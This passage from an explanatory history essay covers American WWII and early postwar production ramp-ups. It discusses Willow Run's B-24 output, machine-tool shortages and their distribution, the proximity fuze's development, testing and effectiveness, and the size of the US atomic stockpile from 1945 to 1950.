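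By then the Army needed fewer B-24s. Johnstone notes that by March 1944 Willow Run was making more than 400 bombers a month, more than the air force could absorb in the field. B-24 deliveries from all plants peaked at 964 in May 1944 and had fallen to 469 by December. The government cut Ford's order while the company was planning for 650 a month, because the war against Japan required the longer-range B-29. As early as August 1943, the Army had ordered cuts of up to 200 B-24s so that factories could make spare parts for the ones already flying.

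Whether Willow Run was late also depends on what it was reasonable to expect. Quigley recounts that Bill Knudsen, the head of General Motors, whom Roosevelt had brought in to organise war production, expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Three years from the contracts of early 1941 is early 1944, when Willow Run passed 400 a month. The plant was slow compared with Ford's promises and with most other aircraft makers, but it matched Knudsen's forecast almost exactly.

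The charge is fair for 1942 and most of 1943. Fort Worth, which used Consolidated's methods and had managers and engineers from San Diego, started from contracts of the same date as Willow Run's and delivered almost as many aircraft in 1943, though it had the advantage of assembling kits that other plants had made. In 1944 Willow Run delivered two and a half times as many aircraft as Fort Worth. Ford's approach was better for a long war, in which the factory could use its tools for thousands of aircraft, and worse if the Army needed the first thousand quickly. Despite its much higher peak rate, Willow Run did not overtake San Diego's running total of complete B-24s until 1945.

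## Machine tools, jigs and fixtures as the pacing item

Builders finished Willow Run in six months and some other American war plants in as little as 30 days, but a new plant could make nothing until its machine tools arrived. Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out the government's system of priorities for machine tools. According to the magazine's history, *1940s*, he found that many officials were sure the country needed new plants but didn't realise that "the buildings would be worthless" without tools.

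From 1940 to 1942 machine tools were often the pacing item, the input whose late arrival sets the date of the whole programme. In the spring of 1941 Curtiss-Wright, Ford, Allison and Continental Motors all delivered aircraft engines late because they lacked machine tools. The Martin aircraft plant at Omaha was due to have all its tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half. *The Production Record* notes that almost every major aircraft manufacturer named machine tools as its chief problem at some point between 1940 and 1943, though no statistics can show how much delay the shortage actually caused. Aircraft makers also had an interest in blaming a supplier, and TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* called the machine-tool industry their "best alibi".

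After a machine arrived, mechanics had to install it and run trial parts until they came out within tolerance. Toolmakers also had to design and cut the jigs, fixtures and dies for each part. That work took highly skilled machinists, whom machine tool builders also needed. In 1942 TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* estimated the whole delay by working back from the weapons then in use. Most had left the factory six months earlier, the factories had opened in 1941, and their owners had ordered the machine tools in late 1940. On that reckoning, machine tools built in 1942 would produce weapons for late 1943 or 1944.

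### How far output rose

| Period | American machine-tool output |
|---|---|
| 1938 | $145 million |
| 1939 | $200 million |
| 1940 | $400–450 million |
| 1941 | $750–840 million |
| 1942 | $1.2–1.5 billion |
| 1943, to June | About $100 million a month |

The 1938 figure comes from *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a reprinted wartime article, and the 1939 figure from TIME's *Manufacturing*. The ranges for 1940 and 1941 cover press reports and the trade association's totals, which differ slightly. The association expected $1.5 billion for 1942. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2016) gives average shipments of $100 million a month between April 1942 and June 1943, equivalent to $1.2 billion a year. American Machinist dates the peak to 1942, so output may already have been falling by mid-1943.

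Annual machine-tool output rose by a factor of 6 to 7.5 from 1939 to 1942. It rose at least twelvefold from the 1929 to 1938 average, which was about $100 million a year. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), by the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, gives a similar figure of more than ten times the pre-war average within three years. The claim that annual output rose fiftyfold during the war can't be right, at least in value, because a fiftyfold rise from 1939 would mean $10 billion a year. Early in 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of American war production, asked toolmakers for $166 million a month, or about $2 billion a year, and they don't seem to have reached even that.

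The Board's own statements also need some care. In December 1942 it announced that output was fifteen times greater than in 1939, as Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) reported. It also put unfilled orders at over $1 billion, enough for nine months' work at the current rate. That implies output of about $110 million a month, less than seven times the 1939 level. The Board may have compared current output with a poor month in 1939, or counted machines instead of dollars.

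### Getting the machines to the plants that needed them

In 1940 most toolmakers resisted government pressure to expand and preferred to ration machines among their customers. Their business had always swung between boom and collapse, and a firm that doubled its factory for the war might go bankrupt after it. The fear was reasonable, since the industry built about 800,000 machine tools during the war and 300,000 surplus machines then came onto the market.

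The number of people building machine tools rose from 43,000 in 1939 to 110,000 in 1941. The government also brought in firms from other industries, which built proven designs. One General Motors plant used an established toolmaker's patterns to make planers, which cut large flat surfaces, and factories that had built printing presses made other types of machine tool. On 30 April 1941 Roosevelt called for toolmakers to work around the clock, seven days a week. An account quoted by Rosenblatt says the machine-tool bottleneck improved somewhat but "always remained narrow", and attributes this to a shortage of craftsmen, who lived in only a few parts of the country.

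Output couldn't meet demand, so officials had to decide which buyers would wait. By January 1942 the War Production Board (1942) had "E" orders to control the distribution of machine tools and other equipment, "P" orders to give manufacturers a preference rating for the materials and parts they needed, and "L" orders to limit the production of consumer goods. After Pearl Harbor the government also set up a pool of commonly used machine tools, which it sold or leased to manufacturers. *The Production Record* calls this pool "very helpful". The pool presumably let toolmakers build standard models without waiting for individual buyers, and let officials send each machine to a plant that could use it at once.

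Public money removed some of the risk. The Defense Plant Corporation, a government company, paid for new factories and leased machine tools to firms such as North American Aviation. A 1920 law had already allowed the army and navy to place "educational orders", which paid for a firm's special tools and gave its workers practice at military work. Naval History and Heritage Command's *gearing up victory* describes these orders as part of an effort to avoid the procurement problems of the First World War.

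Britain and the United States competed for the same machine tools. Britain took about a fifth of American output in 1940. That October the Army Air Corps asked for a ban on exporting any machine tool that could help make aircraft, but Britain's need was too urgent for a complete ban. In 1942 the United States sent Britain 47,000 machine tools, 18,000 of which went to the British aircraft industry.

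The American aircraft industry had most of its tools by the end of 1942, about two and a half years after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. It took that long even though the aircraft makers had ordered early and fared better than many others.

The shortage came back during the Korean War. In 1952 no supplier would promise an Alabama firm a new surface grinder in less than 15 months. A Houston company had ordered a lathe in September 1950 for delivery the following May, and after five postponements it expected the machine in June 1952. Under the priority system, small manufacturers needed a defence contract to qualify for a machine tool, but they often needed the tool to bid for the contract. Meanwhile, surplus machines from the previous war stood idle in schools, including a lathe in Florida that nobody had ever uncrated.

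### Machine tools that make machine tools

Toolmakers could not expand quickly, partly because they needed machine tools themselves. To build a lathe, a factory cuts the flat surfaces of the bed on a planer or milling machine, turns the spindle on another lathe, finishes the spindle on a grinder and cuts the gears on gear-cutting machines. So each new machine tool can go either to a weapons factory or to a toolmaker to help build more machine tools.

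In an invented example, toolmakers have 1,000 machines, and every ten produce one new machine a month. Weapons factories start with none, and each machine they receive makes one weapon a month, beginning the month after delivery. Under the first plan, all the new machines go to weapons factories. Under the second, half go to the toolmakers for the first six months, then all go to weapons factories.

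| Month | Weapons that month, first plan | Second plan | Weapons so far, first plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 276 | 1,500 | 802 |
| 12 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 6,600 | 4,853 |
| 24 | 2,300 | 2,618 | 27,600 | 27,427 |
| 36 | 3,500 | 4,226 | 63,000 | 69,299 |

After six months of diversion, the toolmakers have 1,340 machines and can turn out 134 a month instead of 100. Monthly weapons output overtakes the first plan's in month 15, and total output catches up in month 25. The diversion therefore delays victory if the decisive quantity is 5,000 weapons, but hastens it if the quantity is 60,000.

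The example overstates the benefit of diversion, because it assumes that toolmakers can find skilled workers for every extra machine and that all machines are equally useful. The second assumption was far from true in the war, when a factory with plenty of ordinary lathes could still be waiting for one thread grinder. According to Ristuccia and Tooze, the total number of machine tools in American metalworking rose by about 60 to 70% between the start of 1940 and the end of 1944. Over the same period the number of thread grinders rose nearly eightfold, to 5,941, and the number of honing and lapping machines, which give parts a very fine finish, rose almost sevenfold, to 16,134. They call such types "bottleneck tools".

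### General-purpose and special-purpose machines

An engine lathe, the standard general-purpose lathe, can make many different parts, but a skilled machinist has to set it up and guide the cuts. A multiple-spindle automatic lathe works on several pieces at once with little help from an operator, but it pays only when a factory needs large numbers of the same part. In Germany in 1942, an engine lathe cost about 6,000 Reichsmarks and a multiple-spindle automatic about 27,900. The turret lathe is a compromise between the two, in which a skilled worker presets the tools and an unskilled one then brings each into position with levers and switches.

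General-purpose machines are useful early in a ramp-up because they can still be used after a design change. Special machines and tooling, such as the steel dies at Willow Run, give higher output later. Special equipment also limits how far a civilian factory can convert to making weapons.

When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge plant near Detroit, its existing tools met only about 10% of the need, and the rest had to be new. Ford already made car engines in huge numbers, but a Ford V8 of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower and weighed nearly seven pounds per horsepower, while an aircraft engine produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower and weighed one or two pounds per horsepower. To save that much weight, workers had to machine away more metal and keep to much finer tolerances.

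Conversion was still worth doing, because car firms had managers, trained workers and suppliers, which a new company would have had to find. American carmakers built their last civilian cars in February 1942, and the industry went on to make about 56% of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines the country produced during the war. Some of the car firms' machines were also useful elsewhere. In February 1942, officials were searching the industry for scarce metalworking machines, according to Victory (1942), an official bulletin. *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study for the American emergency agency, concluded that in a major mobilisation, existing defence capacity matters much less than the ability to build and convert other capacity. The Rouge figure suggests that a planner should rely on a car factory for buildings and people, but expect to buy most of the tools.

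### German and American machine stocks

For decades historians contrasted American mass production on special-purpose machines with German craft production on general-purpose machines. American investigators who surveyed German industry at the end of the war found more machine tools per worker than in the United States. They argued that German firms had hoarded general-purpose machines as protection against inflation.

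Ristuccia and Tooze tested this story by matching German machine censuses and sales records with surveys by *American Machinist*, which scaled up the returns from a large sample of firms.

| Date | German machine tools | American machine tools | German machines per worker (American level = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 702,000 | 1,048,000 | 0.91 |
| 1938 (Germany), 1940 (US) | 990,000 | 941,000 | 0.97 |
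| January 1945 | 1,565,000 | 1,518,000 | 1.47 |

The old contrast between German and American industry was partly true in 1930. Germany had about half as many production grinders and automatic lathes per worker as America, though about as many turret lathes. It then bought many modern machines, and by 1945 it had three-quarters as many production grinders per worker as America and nearly as many automatic and semi-automatic lathes combined. Hoarding old machines can't explain this, because Germany's machines were newer on average than America's at the end of the 1930s. The contrast also exaggerated America's reliance on mass production. Ristuccia and Tooze cite an estimate by the historian Philip Scranton that pure mass production accounted for only 12.2% of the value added by American metalworking firms in 1923.

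The older view that Germany relied on general-purpose machine tools and the United States on special-purpose ones is still partly true. In 1945 Germany had nearly three times as many engine lathes per worker as the United States, and less than a third as many multiple-spindle automatics. But the surveys count machines without their jigs and fixtures, and a turret lathe with a fixture for one part is in practice a special-purpose machine. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what factories bought than of how they worked.

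The number of machine tools a country has is a poor guide to its output when other things are scarce. Germany ended the war with slightly more machine tools than the United States, but in 1944 American factories made more than one and a half times as many combat munitions, by value, as all the Axis countries together, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The comparison is imperfect because German industry was under bombing and relied heavily on forced labour.

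### From tools to materials to labour

Aluminium became a major difficulty for the American aircraft industry as the tool shortage eased. Even when smelters produced enough metal in total, factories could still be short of the forgings, extrusions and high-strength sheet that aircraft needed. In March 1942 Robert Lovett of the War Department told Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's adviser, that Ford could double its daily output of 2,000-horsepower engines if it could get enough aluminium.

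Officials disagreed about how real the materials shortage was. Aircraft firms blamed it for their late deliveries, and the Army Air Forces agreed. War Production Board officials replied that the firms ordered badly and hoarded metal. Both could be right, since a firm that expects a shortage has good reason to hoard, and hoarding makes the shortage worse. In the second quarter of 1943 the Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated steel, copper and aluminium across the munitions industry. After that summer, aluminium held up aircraft production only in isolated cases, and by the end of the year the government had cancelled three new extrusion plants.

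Components such as engines and electric motors caused trouble for at least half of 1943. The Board reported that in 1944 plants and materials were largely sufficient for the first time, and only labour was really tight. The country had enough workers overall, though, but lacked particular skills in particular towns, and these shortages shifted whenever the armed forces changed their orders. *The Production Record* questions whether the aircraft industry ever faced an overall labour shortage.

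Old bottlenecks could return. Planners had cut aluminium production in 1944 for fear of a surplus, but then raised their munitions targets after the German attack in the Ardennes that December. They had also underestimated how much aluminium the B-29 would need. By February 1945 the Army was releasing 1,000 soldiers for 90 days to work in an aluminium plant in Tennessee.

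## The proximity fuze and the ramp-up of components

The companies that assembled the proximity fuze depended on suppliers even more than aircraft makers, which bought engines and propellers from other firms. Each fuze needed radio tubes, a battery, plastic parts and a detonator, all of which had to survive being fired from a gun, a requirement few peacetime products had to meet.

With the earlier time fuze, gunners estimated when the shell would reach the aircraft and set the fuze to burst at that moment, so a slight error wasted the shell. With the proximity fuze, they still had to aim well but no longer had to time the burst. The fuze sent out a continuous radio wave and picked up the echo from any nearby aircraft. The echo grew stronger as the shell approached, and at about 70 feet it triggered an electronic switch that detonated the shell.

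The radio had to fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle. Firing the gun accelerated it at 20,000 times the force of gravity and left it spinning almost 500 times a second. The most fragile parts were its five glass tubes, which did the work that transistors do today. British scientists thought no one could make such a fuze rugged enough for a gun during the war, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, which reprints the American developers' reports.

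One afternoon in 1940, the physicist Merle Tuve asked a colleague, Richard Roberts, whether a glass tube could survive being fired from a gun. That evening an old radio tube withstood 8,000 g. The memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts* recounts that another withstood 20,000 g the next morning, when Roberts's group attached it to a lead ball and dropped it from the top of a building. But making millions of rugged tubes was much harder than making a few. Porter writes in an account of the project that most people thought mass-producing a gun-proof fuze was unrealistic.

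### From the first request to the first kill

The Navy asked for a proximity fuze on 12 August 1940. Five days later the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian science for the war, set up Section T, named after its chairman, Tuve. Most of the dates below come from *The VT Fuze*, a chapter of Rowland and Boyd's official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance (1953). The date of the first accepted fuzes comes from NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons.

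| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1940 | Section T starts work |
| September 1941 | A complete fuze works at the end of its flight |
| November 1941 | The Navy brings in Crosley, a maker of radios |
| 29 January 1942 | 52% of a test batch work, and the Navy orders pilot production |
| April 1942 | First test against an aircraft, hung from a balloon |
| August 1942 | The cruiser USS Cleveland destroys three radio-controlled aircraft with four bursts |
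| September 1942 | Crosley delivers its first accepted fuzes |
| 5 January 1943 | The cruiser USS Helena shoots down a Japanese dive bomber |
| August 1945 | Total output reaches 22 million |

The Navy funded production before the design was finished. It committed more than $50 million, about 5% of what it eventually spent on fuzes, before anyone had tested one against a real target. When it ordered pilot production in January 1942, the fuze still lacked a satisfactory safety clock, the part that stopped it from going off too close to the ship. The clock wasn't ready until the middle of the year. Because the Navy had already paid for factories, suppliers were making tubes in large numbers by September 1942, a month after the Cleveland test.

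The design kept changing after that, under what Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) calls "fluid specifications". Factories ran pilot lines beside their assembly lines to try out changes. Company engineers resented advice from the scientists, and the two groups often clashed. They eventually split the work, with the scientists handling testing and quality control, the companies running the assembly lines, and the Navy approving design changes. Changes seem to have done less harm than at Willow Run, perhaps because a second production line for a fuze cost far less than one for a bomber.

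Each new model still needed its own ramp-up, and the American and British forces eventually required 30 models. The first British naval fuze was mostly a slimmer version of the American one. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) got a contract for it around autumn 1942, but satisfactory deliveries began only in September 1943. The wax that held the parts in place softened in hot weather. The safety device also failed, because British shells spun more slowly than the machines on which engineers had tested it.

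### Testing a device by destroying it

An inspector could measure an aircraft part and then install it, but fully testing a fuze meant firing it, which destroyed it. Section T therefore judged each batch by firing a sample, about 50 fuzes a day in October 1942. If 35 of the 50 worked, the best estimate for the batch was 70%, but with so small a sample the true figure could easily have been between 57% and 83%. After a month of daily samples, the margin of error on the average was only two or three percentage points.

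The accuracy of a sample depends on how many fuzes the testers fire, and hardly at all on the size of the batch. Firing 50 fuzes tests a batch of 40,000 almost as accurately as a batch of 500, so testing did not have to grow as fast as production.

A failed sample showed that a batch was faulty but not why. To find the cause, Section T fired shells straight up, recovered them and took the fuzes apart. It also tested components separately, for example by spinning a sample of each day's safety switches. Its staff shut down several plants because their components weren't good enough, according to Defense Media Network's *The Creation of the Proximity Fuze*.

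Nobody could write a specification that guaranteed a working fuze. The Navy therefore paid for every fuze built to specification, whether or not it worked, as the Naval Historical Center explains. Manufacturers might otherwise have refused the work or charged heavily for the risk.

### Tubes, batteries and assembly

Tubes were the hardest component to mass-produce. In a September 1944 letter that Johns Hopkins APL quotes, Tuve wrote that five companies had designed tubes rugged enough for successful fuzes.

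| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| First | Never got beyond laboratory production, despite two years of costly pilot lines |
| Second | Never made more than 4,000 a day |
| Third | Never exceeded 20,000 a day, because the design did not suit fast production |
| Fourth | 260,000 a day |
| Fifth | Made two million tubes of poor quality, which the programme set aside |

The fourth company was evidently Sylvania, which joined the programme only in the autumn of 1941. The Navy cancelled the other firms' contracts during 1943 and 1944. Sylvania spread the work over 23 plants and was making more than 400,000 tubes a day by the summer of 1945, two-thirds as many as the whole American tube industry had made in peacetime. Factories were then assembling 70,000 fuzes a day with five tubes each, so they needed 350,000 tubes a day, and the surplus allowed for rejects and testing. The prototypes had given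 little sign of which tube would suit mass production, which was a good reason to back several companies at once.

The first fuzes used dry batteries, which went flat in storage. They lasted up to a year in good conditions but only about three months in the South Pacific. At that rate, a fleet with 90,000 shells would have had to replace 30,000 batteries a month to keep its stock usable. The National Carbon Company solved this with a battery that stayed inactive until the gun fired. The shock of firing broke a small glass container of liquid, and the shell's spin spread the liquid between the battery's plates. The new battery was ready for experiments in February 1942 but did not reach the American fleet until about May 1944. Even then, fuzes deteriorated in storage because moisture got into other electrical parts.

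Five companies did the final assembly: Crosley, Sylvania, RCA, Eastman Kodak and McQuay-Norris. Crosley made 5.2 million fuzes, or 24% of the total, and employed 10,000 people.

Histories put the number of firms in the programme at 87 or at more than 2,000, depending on whether they count suppliers. At the end of 1944, 87 companies held contracts directly with the Bureau of Ordnance and ran 110 plants between them. (Howeth prints "10 plants", probably a misprint for 110.) The larger number comes from the official history of wartime research and includes those companies' suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers. It is the better guide to how many firms could hold up production.

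### Output

| Period | Fuzes made | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 1942 | About 15,000 | 500 |
| To December 1943 | 1.3 to 2 million | 2,800 to 4,400 |
| 1944 | 8.3 million | 23,000 |
| January to mid-August 1945 | 11.8 to 12.5 million | 52,000 to 55,000 |

Johns Hopkins APL gives 1.29 million fuzes for the US Navy and Army by December 1943, while *The VT Fuze* gives almost 2 million. The lower figure may leave out fuzes for the British. The range for 1945 is the total of 22,073,481 minus the earlier output.

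Daily output rose from 500 in October 1942 to more than 40,000 at the end of 1944, doubling about every four months. The aircraft factories usually levelled off 13 to 15 months after their first delivery, but the fuze programme was still growing after nearly three years. It kept adding plants to supply new customers. Late in 1943 the Army asked for fuzes that would burst artillery shells above enemy troops, and the American and British armies eventually used more fuzes than the navies.

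American ships fired only 117,915 proximity-fuzed shells at aircraft during the war, about 0.5% of the fuzes made, according to the U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945). But the decisive quantity was much larger, because nobody knew which ships the enemy would attack. At the end of the war, the fast carrier force alone had about 950 five-inch guns. At an assumed 200 proximity-fuzed shells per gun, that force would have needed 190,000.

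For nearly two years the Allied chiefs of staff allowed the fuze to be used only over water, so that the enemy could not recover and copy a dud. They fully lifted the ban in December 1944, more than three years after the first complete fuze worked. The Army had a stockpile by then, so the delay in using the fuze on land was partly due to secrecy.

### The "80 percent job"

NavWeaps reproduces the rules Tuve posted for his staff. He told them to aim for "an 80 percent job" and said that in a war a grade of D was good enough but an F was fatal. The 80% described how polished the work should be; the Navy required only 50% of proximity fuzes to function, although mechanical time fuzes worked 90 to 95% of the time. By the end of the war, new proximity fuzes worked 70 to 80% of the time.

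Tuve's rule applied only to failures that did little harm. The Navy could accept so many duds because each wasted only one shell, whereas a cracked hull could sink a ship. But a shell that exploded near the gun could kill the crew, so the Navy allowed no more than one muzzle burst in a million rounds.

The value of waiting for a better fuze depended on how fast output was growing. If output doubles every four months, starting two months later leaves about 29% fewer fuzes on any later date. Raising reliability from 50% to 70% gives 40% more working fuzes from the same output, which almost cancels the loss. A longer delay would have left the fleet with fewer working fuzes. Section T largely avoided the choice by improving the fuze as production began, and a factory-made batch scored 70% a few months after the 52% test.

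### How much better the fuze was

In 1943 proximity fuzes made up 25% of the five-inch shells that American ships fired at aircraft, and *The VT Fuze* credits them with 51% of those guns' kills. Rounding the kills to 50%, the advantage per shell was

(50 ÷ 25) ÷ (50 ÷ 75) = 3

The result already accounts for duds because the count of shells fired includes those that failed. If 70% of the proximity fuzes actually worked, a rate of only 23% would have been enough to match the time fuze.

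The Navy's totals for each year give a less tidy picture.

| Year | Proximity-fuzed shells per kill | Time-fuzed shells per kill | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 150 | 592 | 4.0 |
| 1944 | 421 | 1,157 | 2.7 |
| 1945 | 366 | 627 | 1.7 |
| All three years | 340 | 740 | 2.2 |

The 1943 row comes from dividing the Navy's totals, which give proximity fuzes 57% of the kills, not 51%. The kills-per-shell figures printed beside those totals imply a 3.3-fold advantage. According to the U.S. Navy summary, analysts found the fuze about three times as effective as time fuzes, but it doesn't show how they reached that figure.

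Other estimates are much higher. Defense Media Network quotes a claim that proximity fuzes were nearly 600% more effective by 1945, and a book by Ralph Baldwin gives a ratio of six to one for the last ten months of the war. The Navy's totals for 1945 don't support either figure as a fleet average, though they may understate the advantage. The carrier force opened fire at long range with a high share of proximity fuzes, which lowered the fuzes' measured effectiveness. Ships with more proximity fuzes may also have had better radar, which would have raised it. When several ships fired at one aircraft, someone had to judge which shell had brought it down.

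A separate wartime study covered only carrier groups, which had the best records. Against suicide aircraft, the guns needed 200 proximity-fuzed shells per kill or 1,000 time-fuzed ones, a fivefold advantage. Against other aircraft, the figures were 550 and 1,000. William O'Neil, chief scientist of the Center for Naval Analyses, told NavWeaps that he considered these numbers sounder but "would not bet the farm" on any of them. An average advantage of twofold to threefold seems reasonable, and a larger one against aircraft diving straight at a ship.

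Shells with proximity fuzes accounted for only about 15% of the aircraft that American ships' guns shot down, and smaller guns firing ordinary shells got most of the rest. The 15% leaves out attackers that the proximity-fuzed shells drove off. The early fuzes could go off over waves when a shell flew low, which made them less useful against torpedo bombers until an improved model arrived in about May 1944. Even in 1945, only 41% of the five-inch shells the fleet fired at aircraft had proximity fuzes.

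## The American atomic stockpile from 1945 to 1950

The atomic bomb took three weeks to get from its first working prototype to its first kill, compared with sixteen months for the proximity fuze. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Its head, General Leslie Groves, described the test in *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War* (1945). American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Hiroshima bomb was a different, untested type.

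The gap was so short because the project had built its factories before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Both are fissile, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and both were very slow and expensive to produce. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, put the programme's spending up to mid-1946 at $2.05 billion. Building enough bombs for a war against the Soviet Union took years longer.

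### Whether two bombs were decisive

In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), written in April, Groves predicted that the bomb "should be a decisive factor" in ending the war sooner. He planned to use more than two, and under the order of 25 July the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as the project had them ready. On 10 August Groves (1945) reported that the factories had gained four days and that a third bomb should be ready for use after 17 or 18 August. The *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (1945) listed three or four bombs for September, and planners thought the rate might reach seven in December. If output had risen evenly from three to seven, the United States would have had about 20 more bombs from September through December.

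Truman halted the atomic bombing on 10 August. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (1945) includes the army chief of staff's reply that nobody was to drop the third bomb on Japan without the President's express authority. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, before that bomb was due.

The argument that the bombs were decisive rests largely on timing. Japan's leaders were deadlocked over peace terms until the emperor intervened on the night after Nagasaki, and his surrender broadcast mentioned a cruel new bomb. But the Soviet Union had declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria hours before the Nagasaki attack, which ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would mediate. The emperor's message to his armed forces two days after the broadcast cited the Soviet attack and left out the bomb. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, and Sadao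 Asada to the bombs.

Japan had also lost most of its navy and merchant shipping, and conventional raids had burned large parts of most of its big cities. American officials were still weighing other ways to end the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to invade the island of Kyushu, while Secretary of War Henry Stimson hoped to avoid an invasion by using the bomb or redefining the surrender terms. The Allied reply to Japan's first offer left room for the emperor to stay, which made surrender easier to accept.

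The bombs and the Soviet attack came within four days of each other, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. The bombs probably brought the surrender forward, but Japan was already close to defeat. Japan's leaders couldn't know how few bombs were left, and a second one three days after the first may have suggested a steady supply.

### Two sets of stockpile figures

The government kept the size of the stockpile secret for decades. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the atomic energy law's main author, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only a few officials knew. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The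 last column comes from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

| Year | Built | Retired | Official stock | NRDC stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 6 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 3 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 264 | 135 | 299 | 369 |

The NRDC series is much higher than the official one but is derived from it. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives the same numbers as NRDC in a standard work of historical statistics. Each NRDC figure is the average of the official figures for that year and the next. For 1948, for example, (50 + 170) ÷ 2 = 110. The same holds, after rounding, for NRDC's total stockpile in every year up to 1959. NRDC evidently treated the official figures as mid-year counts and estimated the December stock as halfway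 between them.

The official totals for 1946 and 1947 were probably counted at the end of June. They match the figures from Norris and colleagues, who give at least nine bombs by 30 June 1946 and 13 by the end of June 1947, and the government's financial year then ended on 30 June. If the counts were made in June, the official and NRDC series describe the same stockpile six months apart, and the NRDC figures are the better guide to the year-end stock from 1946 onwards. The official figure of 2 for 1945 can hardly be a June count, because the first test was in July, so NRDC's figure of 6 for that December is doubtful. The Department of Energy's table doesn't date its counts, so the June date is an inference.

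Before the government released most of the numbers, Norris and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 700 bombs by 1950, more than twice the official total.

Even the official count for the first years overstates how many bombs the air force could have dropped at short notice, because each "bomb" in the stockpile was a set of parts. Crews had to assemble the early type shortly before use because they could not keep it assembled for long. In early 1947 there were probably parts for only about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The number may have fallen from nine because the military exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

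### Why the stock barely grew in 1946 and 1947

In July 1945, planners hoped for seven bombs in December alone. The official figures show seven for all of 1946 and four for 1947. When the war ended, nobody had settled how many bombs to make or who should make them. Groves put off long-range plans until January 1946 while he waited for a law, and Congress spent much of that year debating who should control the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over in January 1947, but the Senate did not confirm its chairman, David Lilienthal, until April.

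By then the supply of plutonium was in doubt. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history, recounts that new reactors at Hanford would take at least two years to build and that the existing ones might not last that long. Most of the uranium ore came from one mine in the Belgian Congo. Miners would exhaust most of its accessible ore during 1947, and the owners might then have to close it for a year to sink a new shaft. Britain had also obtained half of the ore delivered between April and December 1946. Hanford's used fuel still contained uranium, but the Commission had yet to develop an industrial process for recovering it.

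Even with enough plutonium, the Commission would have been short of other parts. A naval station at Inyokern, California, made the bombs' explosive castings, and it produced acceptable ones only after months of failure. Groves had approved more buildings there in October 1946, but construction had not started six months later. Another component came from temporary facilities that the chemical company Monsanto ran at Dayton, Ohio. In April 1947 the Commission's weapons director, James McCormack, considered these two components the most critical shortages. Such manufacturing problems limited how many bombs the country could have ready that spring, although plutonium was the limit on production over several years.

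Los Alamos, which had designed the bomb, was poorly equipped to help. Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945, and those who stayed lived in substandard wartime housing. The laboratory still purified the uranium and plutonium metal itself because there were no permanent plants for that work yet. At Sandia, its engineering branch near Albuquerque, technicians worked in about a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings and sorted through parts left over from the war.

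Scientists had also assembled the wartime bombs. Abrahamson's account of the army unit that took over this work quotes one scientist as saying that a team of experts needed a week to assemble a bomb. In August 1946 the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, warned Groves that factories could produce the parts faster than the army could find and train people to put them together.

Groves had begun forming such a unit at Sandia under Colonel Gilbert Dorland, who started with about 60 young engineering officers. None had studied atomic energy. Dorland divided the assembly into three jobs, so each officer had less to learn and the three groups could work at the same time. They also tested parts in advance and stored some sections ready-made. Assembly time fell from days to hours. In November 1947 the officers flew six partly assembled bombs to an airfield in Utah and finished assembling them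 there. The flight took a long route meant to tire the officers as much as an overseas flight would. A bomber dropped one of the bombs without its nuclear material, and its explosives went off at the right height.

### What Truman learned in 1947

In early April 1947 the Commission told Truman that the country did not have enough bombs to meet its security needs. Hewlett and Duncan call the news "shocking", and Abrahamson quotes someone present who recalled that the President "looked grim and gray". At a meeting on 16 April, Truman read a memorandum on production that had blanks for the numbers, which Lilienthal supplied aloud. Truman then asked Lilienthal to write them in and keep the document himself, because it was too sensitive for the White House files.

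James Forrestal, who became Secretary of Defense later that year, was counting on the American monopoly on the bomb to make up for a rapidly shrinking army. Truman's policy towards the Soviet Union was hardening, and other governments assumed that great atomic power backed it. That assumption may have deterred an attack as effectively as real bombs would have, but it would not have helped win a war.

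### What changed between 1948 and 1950

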